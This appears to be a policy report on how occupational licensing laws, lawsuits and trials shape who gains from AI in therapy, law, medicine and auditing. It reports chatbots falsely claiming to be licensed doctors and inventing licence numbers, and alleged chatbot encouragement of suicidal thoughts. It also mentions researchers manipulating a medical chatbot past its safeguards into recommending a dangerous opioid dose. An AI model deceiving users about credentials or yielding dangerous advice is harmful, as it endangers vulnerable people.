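American pharmacies bought their own robots, so pharmacists kept supervising the work. In other occupations, an unlicensed outsider introduced the cheaper technology, and practitioners asked a licensing board, a court or a legislature to stop it. The letters, testimony, votes and judgments from these disputes show who wanted a restriction and what danger they cited, but rarely what customers paid afterwards. They also leave out entrepreneurs who read a warning letter and never opened a business.

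### Protecting the public or protecting practitioners

States may license an occupation because customers need protection or because practitioners want fewer competitors. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. Their database records when each of 48 states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020.

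To measure the need for protection, they scored each occupation on the consequences of an error, the complexity of the work and the amount of customer contact. People in a licensed job may describe it as riskier than it is, so the economists used software to predict the scores from written descriptions of the tasks, including government job dictionaries from 1939 and 1977. Occupations that scored one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average on risk were 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. The difference was also 7 points for complexity, and 9 for customer contact. There are exceptions, such as barbers, who score well below average on risk and complexity but need a licence in every state.

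To measure practitioners' influence, Carollo and colleagues first looked at immigration before 1940. Immigrants tended to settle near people from the same country and enter the same trades as them, so the economists could predict which trades in which states would face new competitors. Those trades were more likely to become regulated than the same trades in other states.

They also collected the founding dates of 411 state professional associations in nine occupations. Within five years of an association's founding, its occupation was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated than in states without one, with no such rise beforehand. Some practitioners may have founded an association because they already wanted a law, so the association itself may not have caused the full increase. Founding a state association had no effect for civil engineers, whose national society at first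 opposed licensing.

Both explanations hold, and they can apply to the same law. Practitioners earn more when a rule shuts out competitors, and also when it raises quality enough that customers will pay more. So a profession's financial interest in a rule does not prove that it made up the danger it cites.

The results suggest that AI will lead to more restrictions, since it too gives practitioners new competitors. Laws also spread between neighbouring states. From 1980 to 2020, a state whose neighbours all regulated an occupation was more than twice as likely as average to start regulating it in any given year. Three of the seven states that Ruder lists as banning AI therapy chatbots are in New England.

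### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Around 2003, spas and shopping-mall kiosks started offering the service with a lamp and a peroxide gel that customers applied themselves. Dentists charged several hundred dollars, while kiosks usually charged less than $200. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries.

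Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. State law reserved the removal of stains from teeth for dentists but didn't mention whitening. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening kiosks and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also wrote to shopping malls and persuaded the cosmetology board to warn its own licence holders, and the kiosks closed.

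The board argued that an untrained person could damage teeth and gums or overlook a disease that caused the stain. Peroxide can irritate gums, and a dentist might notice decay that kiosk staff would miss. But drugstores sold similar products for use at home, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found substantial evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

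The FTC charged North Carolina's dental board with illegally excluding competitors. The board replied that competition law doesn't apply to a state agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, holding that a board controlled by practitioners is exempt from competition law only when other state officials actively supervise its decisions. The dissenting justices objected that the board was a state agency regardless of who sat on it, and that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners "control" a board.

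The price gap shows roughly what a customer lost when the kiosks closed. It doesn't show whether dentists raised their own fees, and the outcome of the case didn't depend on whether they did.

The ruling also left states free to restrict teeth whitening openly. Connecticut's dental commission had decided that only a dentist could aim a whitening lamp at a customer's mouth, although customers could legally aim it themselves. A federal appeals court upheld the rule a few months after the Supreme Court's decision. Two of the three judges added that a state may favour one group of businesses over another without any other justification.

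### LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar

LegalZoom, founded in 2001, sells legal documents online. Customers answer questions, and software puts their answers into a template for a document such as a will or a company's founding papers. In 2008 the North Carolina State Bar, which licenses lawyers, told LegalZoom that this was unauthorised practice of law. A typist may copy a customer's words into a form, but the bar considered it legal advice when software chose the clauses.

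The stated risk was that customers would choose the wrong document or sign one that didn't work. A mistake in a will may stay hidden until the person who signed it has died. LegalZoom answered that its customers made the choices themselves, as they would with a book of forms.

LegalZoom sued the North Carolina State Bar in 2011, and the case moved slowly. In 2015, a few months after the state's dental board lost its antitrust case in the Supreme Court, the company filed a second suit under competition law and asked for $10.5 million. Lawyers controlled the bar, as dentists had controlled the dental board. The two sides settled that October, and in 2016 the legislature rewrote the definition of legal practice to exclude document websites that meet certain conditions. A lawyer licensed in the state must review each blank template, customers must be told that the form doesn't replace a lawyer's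 advice, and the company can't disclaim responsibility for its product.

In 1999, a federal judge in Texas banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, and within months the state legislature legalised such software if it carried a clear warning.

LegalZoom sold a simple will for less than $100 in those years, while lawyers often charged several hundred dollars. But LegalZoom kept selling in North Carolina throughout the dispute, so there was no period without it to use as a comparison. It is also unclear how many of its customers would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

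Companies can meet the condition on templates cheaply, because a lawyer reviews each form once and the company can then sell it thousands of times. If the rule had required a lawyer to check every finished will, the cost of that check would have set a minimum price. A chatbot may not qualify for the exemption, because it writes new text for each customer and has no blank template to review.

### Online eye tests

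In 2015 the Chicago company Opternative began selling online vision tests. Customers looked at charts on a computer screen from a measured distance and answered on a phone. An ophthalmologist (a doctor who specialises in eyes) then reviewed the results and wrote a prescription for about $40, often less than half the price of a visit to an optometrist.

Optometrists, who test eyes and usually also sell glasses, lobbied against Opternative's online eye test. In 2016, South Carolina passed a law that barred prescriptions based only on such a test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, objecting that it used health rules to protect one industry from competition, but the legislature overrode the veto. Georgia restricted the tests the same year. Opternative sued South Carolina with help from the Institute for Justice. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2021.

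Unlike the kiosks and LegalZoom, Opternative had a licensed professional approve every prescription. The law still blocked it, because the dispute was between doctors who used the technology and optometrists whose shops depended on eye exams to bring in customers. On Opternative's side, online sellers of contact lenses also had money at stake, since they gain when customers don't need to visit a shop.

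The safety argument was better here than in the whitening case. Glaucoma can destroy part of a person's vision before they notice, and an online test doesn't look inside the eye. Someone who gets a new prescription from home every year may put off the exam that would find the disease. But the risk is small for most young adults. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends a first full exam at 40 for people without symptoms or risk factors, and a state could have limited online tests to younger customers instead of banning them.

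Federal regulation, along with state laws, kept Opternative's original test off the market. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company that it was selling a medical device without clearance. The company, renamed Visibly, withdrew the test and in 2022 received clearance for a narrower product that checks how well people aged 22 to 40 see with their existing glasses or contact lenses.

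No good before-and-after study measures how the bans affected the price of eye exams. The nearest evidence concerns older rules that stopped optometrists from working in department stores or opening several branches. The economist Deborah Haas-Wilson estimated in 1986 that such rules raised the price of an exam and glasses by 5 to 13 percent and did not improve the quality of the exams.

### Three kinds of AI law

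By late 2026, most state laws on AI in licensed work either banned false claims to hold a licence, required a professional's approval, or banned the service. These approaches have very different effects on price. In an invented example, a therapist charges $150 for a one-hour first assessment that a chatbot could do for $2. Checking the chatbot's assessment takes the therapist ten minutes, which costs $25 at the same hourly rate.

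| What the law does | Lowest legal price | Who benefits from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Bans a false claim to hold a licence | $2 | Patients, if chatbot companies compete |
| Requires a therapist to approve each assessment | $27 | Patients if therapists compete on price, otherwise therapists |
| Bans assessment by chatbot | $150 | Nobody, and therapists keep their clients |

A rule requiring licence holders' approval can give them a new gain, because they can assess six people an hour and no company can sell the service without them. As in the earlier model, how much of that gain they keep depends on how many therapists there are and how hard they compete. A minimum time for each check would limit how far the price could fall.

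A ban on AI therapy protects therapists' earnings from chatbot competition. Most bans still let therapists use AI for notes, scheduling and billing, so they also keep the time saved on paperwork.

### Chatbots that claim a licence

California's AB 489, passed in 2025, bars AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Tennessee's 2026 law similarly targets AI that a company presents to the public as a qualified mental health professional, so Ruder's count of seven bans includes at least one law that is closer to an advertising rule.

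In May 2026 Pennsylvania used its existing medical licensing law to sue Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, because some of the characters claimed to be doctors. White (2026), in *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, then tested other sites for the news organisation Spotlight PA. Characters on five of them gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The Replika character at first declined to give medical advice and invented a number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test.

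The harm can be serious. *SB 903* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to his mother's lawsuit, the chatbot claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on what caused his death.

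These laws deprive customers of almost nothing, because a company can keep selling its product if it describes it truthfully. The FTC took a similar approach to DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, but it could stay in business.

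An Illinois law firm had also sued DoNotPay for unauthorised practice, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm hadn't shown that it lost any clients or income. The need to show such losses may make it hard for private firms to challenge AI in court, which would give them more reason to turn to legislatures.

### SB 903 and the professional's approval

California's SB 903 would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. It would have let mental health professionals use AI for paperwork and support, but not let AI make treatment decisions or produce treatment plans without their approval, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September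 2026. The legislature can override the veto, but it hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades.

A health workers' union and associations of family therapists, psychologists and behavioural health organisations co-sponsored the bill. They argued that chatbots miss signs of crisis that a trained clinician would notice, and that a patient can complain to a licensing board about a therapist but not about a program. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, also said it would keep AI from replacing professionals (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The union had separately complained to regulators that the health company Kaiser Permanente was using an automated system to decide how urgently mental health patients needed care.

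The opponents included TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the state's hospital and medical associations. The associations said that existing licensing law already forbids AI to practise psychotherapy and that the bill would restrict software for screening and scheduling. Doctors usually defend licensing, but this bill would have protected therapists' work, and many doctors and hospitals wanted to use the software.

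TechNet argued that making a clinician approve every screening would delay care in a state where every county is short of mental health workers. Newsom similarly found the bill too broad because it required direct approval even of routine screening results, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post by Azra Bihorac. He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

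Newsom vetoed SB 903 but signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing any function reserved for a licensed health professional. AB 1979 covers far more occupations than SB 903 and keeps a licence holder involved in every reserved task, so the veto mattered less for who keeps the gains from AI than the headlines suggested.

Newsom vetoed a third bill, AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrule an AI system. It would also have limited an employer's or developer's ability to argue in its defense that the clinician should have caught the error. Newsom objected to the first part because the Labor Commissioner would have had to judge clinical questions. Existing liability rules still apply, but without the bill's protections, a clinician who approves hundreds of AI assessments a week may carry much of the blame for the mistakes. A self-employed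 therapist could charge for taking that risk, but a salaried employee might get no extra pay for it while the hospital keeps the time saved.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, which since August 2025 has barred AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients or making treatment decisions. A violation can cost up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for records of sessions. Nevada also barred companies in 2025 from offering AI designed to do the work of a mental health professional. By November 2026, Ruder's list also included Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

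The case for a ban rests mostly on harm to vulnerable people. Besides Setzer's death, the committee's analysis of SB 903 cites the parents of an autistic boy in Texas, who say a fictional psychologist on Character.AI turned him against them. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from going to his family. In one survey, over 90 percent of psychiatrists and counsellors feared that companion chatbots would worsen problems such as delusions or social withdrawal. These allegations and professional opinions don't show how often chatbots do harm, but even one such death is a strong reason for caution.

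The evidence for benefits comes mainly from products built for therapy. In a trial with 70 students, those who used Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, had milder symptoms of depression after two weeks. Dartmouth researchers tested a newer kind of chatbot, Therabot, in a larger trial in 2025. Participants with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average over four weeks, much more than in a group still waiting for access. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when needed, so the result supports supervised use more than unsupervised use.

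A ban on AI therapy may therefore restrict the wrong products. ChatGPT isn't sold as therapy, and neither are most companion chatbots. Yet in a survey cited by the committee, nearly half of the people with mental health problems had used a chatbot for support. A law aimed at therapy products could stop a company from selling a carefully tested one while people go on confiding in a general chatbot. In 2025 Woebot had already closed its consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people, partly because FDA authorisation was hard to get. Laws that require any chatbot to respond safely to talk of suicide, as California's SB 243 does, address the reported deaths more directly.

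There is no evidence yet on how the bans have affected therapists' fees. The bans probably raise the cost of help most for people who can't afford a therapist, because the banned product costs little or nothing. The committee reports that nearly half of American adults with mental health needs have faced barriers to care, such as cost, stigma or a lack of providers.

### Liability for professional advice

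A New York bill, S7263, would make the owner of a chatbot liable for advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. It covers law, medicine and many other professions, and telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. If the bill doesn't pass before New York's two-year legislative session ends in December 2026, it will have to start again.

The argument for the bill is that a patient can sue a careless doctor, while someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice has much less certain legal options. But the bill bases liability on the kind of advice, not on whether the company was careless. A company could block questions about law and medicine in New York, which would work much like a ban. It could also sell the answers through licensed professionals, which would turn the law into an approval requirement. Unlike most therapy bans, the bill would also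 affect general chatbots.

A lawsuit in Illinois tests whether existing law already goes this far. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence. The insurer alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim with it used ChatGPT to try to reopen the claim, dismissed her lawyer and filed dozens of motions. Nippon is seeking about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

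The harm in this case fell on the customer's opponent in a legal dispute, not the customer. This is a real drawback of cheap legal help, since each extra filing takes up the time of a judge and an opposing lawyer. But courts can already penalise people who file baseless motions, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Experiments with looser rules

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work reserved for licensed professionals on its own. In January 2026 it began a trial in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor's approval. The patient pays $4. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the software passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The company also bought malpractice insurance for the system, so an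 injured patient has someone to claim against.

The $4 fee is the clearest price evidence in any of these disputes. It is far below the cost of a doctor's appointment, so patients who would otherwise have booked one get most of the gain. The fee could rise after the trial, since Doctronic has a strong reason to keep it low while trying to persuade other states.

The risk is that a patient's condition has changed in a way the software doesn't ask about, or that a patient lies to it. Security researchers at Mindgard reported manipulating Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending a dangerously high dose of an opioid. The trial doesn't cover opioids, and the public chatbot can't prescribe, but the test showed that a determined user could get around the company's safeguards. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe nationwide if the FDA cleared the product and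 the state agreed. The bill was introduced in January 2025 and will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The rules for lawyers have loosened too. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a *sandbox*, a supervised programme that lets companies offer legal services the normal rules forbid, including through software or non-lawyers. There were few complaints of harm, but the court later tightened the conditions for joining, and the number of participants had fallen sharply by 2025. The programme's reports counted services and complaints rather than fees, so they can't show whether providers or consumers kept the savings.

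Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021 and had approved more than 100 such firms by 2025. Lawyers there still have to do the legal work or supervise it. The change lets outside investors share in gains that only lawyers could own before, but customers benefit only if the new firms compete on price.

England already allowed outside ownership of law firms, and in May 2025 its solicitors' regulator approved Garfield, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. At launch, a letter demanding payment cost £2 and a court claim form £50. Solicitors remain responsible for everything the firm sends. They planned to check every document at first and only a sample later, which would spread the cost of a lawyer's time over many clients. Many small businesses would never pay a solicitor's normal fee to chase a debt of a few hundred pounds, so much of the benefit may go to businesses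 that previously wrote such debts off.

Courts could also loosen the rules by finding that some licences violate the right to free speech. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and treated talk therapy as protected speech. According to Reason, the Institute for Justice now argues that states can't require a licence for any work that consists of talking or advising, including law. Its client Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to see clients by video where she had no licence, lost in New York and won in Washington, D.C.

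A licence requirement is easier to defend than Colorado's ban because it applies whatever the therapist says. If Brokamp's argument succeeded anyway, an unlicensed person with good software could sell therapy or legal advice but could not prescribe drugs. Courts would still have to decide whether a chatbot's own words count as protected speech. The city's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

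## AI in medicine, law and accounting: time saved, fees charged

Most state AI laws in the United States still let licensed professionals use AI if they stay responsible for the result. Trials now measure how much time AI saves doctors and lawyers, and billing records give early evidence of how fees have changed. Few customers have paid less so far, and American health insurers are probably paying more.

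### What the trials of AI scribes found

An *AI scribe* records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The share of American clinicians who use AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, according to a survey cited in GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026).

The best evidence comes from two randomised trials, which assign the software by chance so that enthusiastic doctors can't distort the comparison. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. After two months, Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on each note than before, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI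 scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over 20 patients. DAX saved no measurable time. Doctors used either scribe in only about a third of their visits, which probably limited the savings.

The other trial, Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found a larger effect. In Wisconsin, 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants started using a scribe called Abridge in three groups, in random order. They used it for most of their notes and spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed a few extreme observations.

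Users in both trials reported more benefit than the minutes saved would suggest. At UCLA, DAX users rated their workload about 40 points lower on a 400-point scale, although the software saved them no measurable time. In Wisconsin, 35 percent of practitioners reported high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56 percent without it. Participants knew whether they had the software, which can bias such ratings in its favor. Still, nearly all of the ten participants interviewed in Wisconsin said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away. Much of the doctors' gain was therefore an easier working day, which doesn't appear in records of prices or pay.

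AI scribes may let clinicians give patients more attention. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers in Singapore timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians, with and without a scribe. With the scribe, time spent on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and the share of the consultation with eye contact rose from 70 to 77 percent. Total time per patient hardly changed, so the clinicians didn't see more patients. The study was small and not randomised.

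These savings are modest compared with what a human assistant can achieve. Human scribes in two emergency departments cut doctors' documentation time by 36 percent, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Another review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found only low-certainty evidence that AI scribes save time, and noted that most studies tested one of two products. The trials used software from 2024 and 2025, so current AI scribes may save more.

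### How a tool that saves time can raise the bill

American insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from one to five. The level depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took, and the note has to support it. A doctor who handles a complicated case but writes a thin note may bill it one level too low. An AI scribe writes a fuller note, and some also suggest billing codes.

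Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and bills half of them at level 3, for $90 each, and half at level 4, for $130 each, for a total of $2,200. With a scribe, the doctor fits in one more level-3 patient, and the fuller notes move two other visits from level 3 to level 4. The day's billing rises to $2,370, almost 8 percent more. One more patient gets an appointment, but insurers also pay a total of $80 more for two visits that are the same as before.

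The figures are invented, but three studies of billing records found more visits and more billing. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed clinicians at five academic medical centres. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, looked at 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied a hospital network that gave its doctors access to Abridge at different times. All three studies used difference-in-differences. Two measured billing in *relative value units*, the points Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars.

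| Study | Clinicians | Extra visits for each scribe user | Extra billing for each scribe user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 with a scribe, 6,772 without | 0.49 a week (1.7%) | $167 a month |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 698 with a scribe, 867 without | 0.80 a week (2.8%) | $254 a month (5.8% more units) |
| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868 at one network | 5 to 6 a month | About 20% more units |

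*Dollar figures use Medicare's 2025 rates. Private insurers usually pay more.*

The 20 percent estimate is far above the others. It may partly reflect doctors who see few outpatients, for whom five or six extra visits a month is a large percentage increase. None of the studies was randomised, and at UCSF and most of the five centres, doctors chose whether to use a scribe. Those who signed up may already have been planning to see more patients.

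UCSF had not asked its doctors to see more patients or to bill more for each one, but it reported that visits rose by 2.8 percent and units by 5.8 percent. About half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per patient.

Doctors used only part of the saved time for extra appointments. At the five centres, they spent 16 minutes less on notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. A doctor with 20 scheduled hours a week would save 40 minutes, and the extra half-visit might take 15 of them. The rest presumably went to other work or a slightly earlier finish, although the researchers found no significant fall in after-hours work.

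The clearest gain for patients is extra appointments. With the number of doctors limited, 1.7 to 2.8 percent more visits per doctor is like adding 17 to 28 doctors for every 1,000 who use an AI scribe. The extra visits help where people wait months for an appointment, but they are too few to lower fees, even if insurers and Medicare didn't set fees in advance. Medicare's 2026 efficiency cut would not have reduced fees to reflect the saving either, because it exempted office visits.

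### Better records or inflated bills?

Hospitals and doctors argue, with some evidence, that higher billing corrects years of undercharging. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders rated how well the diagnoses on the bill matched the note, and notes written with the scribe scored 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 without it. At UCSF, insurers didn't reject more claims from doctors with scribes. Aslim and colleagues argue that the extra high-level visits reflect care that doctors gave. Even if they are right, the insurer pays more for care that patients were already getting.

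But doctors were already billing more visits at higher levels before scribes became common. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients. The rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, though, and the analysis has no comparison group of hospitals without scribes. Level-4 billing also rose in doctors' offices across the country over much of that period.

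Insurers' strongest accusations are about hospital stays, where the payment goes up if the patient has complications. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed Blue Cross Blue Shield claims covering about 62 million people. They found that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and attribute roughly a fifth of that increase to hospitals recording more complications without giving more treatment.

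The main example is anaemia caused by blood loss after childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent in three years, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had grown especially fast and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for it.

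According to HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, the hospitals' side replies that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. The fast-growing hospitals also started well below the others, which recorded the diagnosis in 7.9 percent of maternity admissions, so some of the growth may have been catching up. The audit is harder to dismiss, though it covered only one hospital system, which the insurers had chosen as extreme. The analysis also doesn't track which hospitals used AI. Its evidence for AI's role is the timing and announcements by hospitals and software companies, and hospitals were billing for increasingly severe cases long before generative AI.

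BCBSA, an association of insurers, estimates that aggressive AI-enabled coding may account for $2.3 billion of spending nationwide, most of it outpatient. That is less than 0.05 percent of U.S. health care spending. The American Hospital Association replied in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) that insurers have themselves inflated diagnoses to collect more from Medicare. Both sides have money at stake, and both accusations could be true.

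Some insurers have responded by reducing payments or cracking down on coding practices, according to the news site Axios. Lower payments offset the gain from fuller notes, but they can penalise doctors who honestly recorded the time they spent.

If insurers don't recover the money, their customers eventually pay it through premiums, and taxpayers pay it through Medicare. Some patients pay sooner, because higher-level visits can cost them more, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Its researchers are using Medicare claims to measure how scribes affect visits, billing levels and total spending. The size of the effect is uncertain until studies like that finish. Insurers and providers in one working group agreed that billing levels had risen, particularly in 2025, but good data for that year were still missing when Axios reported on the group. Some spending could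 also fall, because less burnout may mean fewer doctors leaving their jobs, as a health economist told NIHCM, a health research foundation.

### The scribe companies' share

AI scribes cost between $99 and more than $600 per doctor per month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*. At $99, a practice that bills an extra $167 to $254 a month keeps 40 to 60 percent of the increase. At $300, it loses money unless it counts the benefit of happier doctors or private insurers pay it much more than Medicare does.

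This gives the companies a reason to promise higher billing as well as saved time. One tells hospitals that its product brings in an additional $13,000 per clinician a year, more than four times the UCSF estimate. The policy brief *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* describes the same shift in marketing and reports that Doximity now gives away a basic scribe. As in the earlier model of software sellers, competition seems to be driving down the price of plain transcription, while companies can still charge for features that increase billing.

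Employed doctors may also receive a share. Aslim and colleagues report that doctors' contracts typically pay a base salary plus a bonus based largely on relative value units. A doctor on such a contract earns more when the scribe raises the billing level, even without seeing more patients. The three studies don't report how doctors' pay changed, so it's unclear from them how much went to doctors and how much to the hospital.

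### Law: faster work at higher rates

Business clients usually pay their lawyers directly and can bargain over the price, so law is a better place than medicine to look for savings reaching customers.

Time savings in legal work can be much larger than for medical notes. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a legal research product called Vincent AI, or without AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent. At unchanged quality, a 34 percent gain cuts a four-hour task to about three hours, and a 140 percent gain cuts it to 100 minutes. The o1-preview model introduced some invented material, but students using Vincent, which draws on a legal database, made about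 as many such errors as students working without AI.

The trial tested students on set exercises. Practising lawyers also spend time in court, in negotiations and on the phone with clients, so the trial may overstate the share of a lawyer's week that AI can speed up. It may also understate how much faster drafting now goes, because the models it used are two years old.

Legal fees have risen rather than fallen. The Thomson Reuters Institute, which tracks large and mid-sized American law firms, found that hourly rates rose by about 7 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation and slightly faster than in 2024. A few American trial lawyers now charge $3,000 an hour. Clients still paid about nine tenths of their fees under ordinary hourly billing.

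Clients can pay less even when hourly rates rise. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour for a six-hour memo, and AI cuts the work to four hours. The bill falls from $3,000 to $2,000. The firm would have to raise its rate by 50 percent to recover the $1,000, and a 7 percent increase would recover only $140. If AI were removing hours on that scale, clients would be paying much less despite higher rates. But the total hours that firms billed also grew in 2025. Either AI had not yet shortened much billable work, or lawyers had filled the time saved with more, such as extra research that clients might not have chosen to buy.

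Professional rules limit how much of the saving a lawyer can keep. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow closely, said in a 2024 opinion that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they work. It added that a flat fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. The hourly rule is simple but hard for clients to check. The flat-fee rule is vaguer, so a firm that halved its time could argue that its fee still reflected the value of the result.

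Flat fees are common in legal work for individuals, such as wills and uncontested divorces, and have been spreading. Clio, which sells software to small law firms, reported in 2024 that firms were charging flat fees for about a third more of their cases than in 2016. Competition could take years to bring these fees down, because many people buy a will only once or twice in their lives and, like many English conveyancing clients, don't compare quotes.

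Large companies have more leverage, but they had obtained little by late 2025. In a survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, and the software company Everlaw, nearly 60 percent of respondents saw no noticeable savings from their outside law firms' use of AI. About two thirds expected to rely less on outside firms because of AI, and the threat of losing work may be more effective than negotiating lower fees. In-house lawyers are also licensed, so no rule stops them from drafting a contract with AI instead of sending it out, and the company then keeps the saving without having to negotiate for it.

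### Auditors: one discount and many increases

Large companies must have their accounts audited every year by licensed auditors. They wouldn't buy more audits if prices fell, so in the earlier model clients should get almost all of the gain from higher productivity, as long as auditors compete.

KPMG International, the coordinating body of one of the four largest accounting firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI or risk losing the work, according to *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The account of the negotiations comes from unnamed people, but company filings show that the audit fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025.

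Besides citing AI, KPMG argued that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. Neither firm would discuss the negotiation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $59,000 was due to AI. KPMG was an unusual client because it sells audits itself and could judge how long one should take. Most companies know far less about their auditor's costs.

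A November 2025 survey by the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average audit fees had risen in every European country but one over the previous year. Wages, inflation and stricter audit requirements may have raised fees by more than AI lowered them, so the increase isn't evidence that auditors kept any savings from AI. Grant Thornton says its fees reflect the cost of its people and technology. KPMG says that running AI systems adds costs and that AI will mainly improve the quality of audits.

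Clients can't easily check that claim, and the firms may not be able to either. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator reported that the largest firms were not formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. Competition is also limited, because four firms audit almost all of the largest companies and auditors can't sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A large company that threatens to leave may therefore have only one or two realistic alternatives.

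The clearest time savings in accounting come from bookkeeping, which mostly needs no licence. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) found that accountants who used AI served 55 percent more clients a week than those who didn't, and that firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Accountants who adopt AI early may be more productive anyway, so the 55 percent figure probably overstates AI's effect.

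### Who receives the gain across the economy

Two wider studies ask how AI has affected workers' pay, and neither separates licensed from unlicensed workers.

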